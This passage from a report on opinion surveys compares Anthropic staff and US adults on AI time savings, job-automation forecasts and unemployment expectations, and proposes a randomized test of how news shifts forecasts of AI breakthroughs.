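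Anthropic's staff are AI specialists, but they aren't neutral. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and they may gain financially if it happens. They also use the best models every day. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Both figures are self-reported and the two groups do different jobs, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from experience with better tools.

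Job differences also affect forecasts about people's own work. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of what they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. A programmer and a nurse could agree about AI's future abilities and still give very different answers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The public and the staff seem to reason similarly about AI's consequences but start from different expectations of its abilities.

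The polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 US adults in late September. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, but there was plenty of other AI news, and the company did not ask what had changed people's minds. Showing a new record to a random half of the participants, as suggested earlier for expert panels, could separate the effect of a record from that of other news. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each half to detect a five-point difference reliably, and both rounds of the survey were larger than that.
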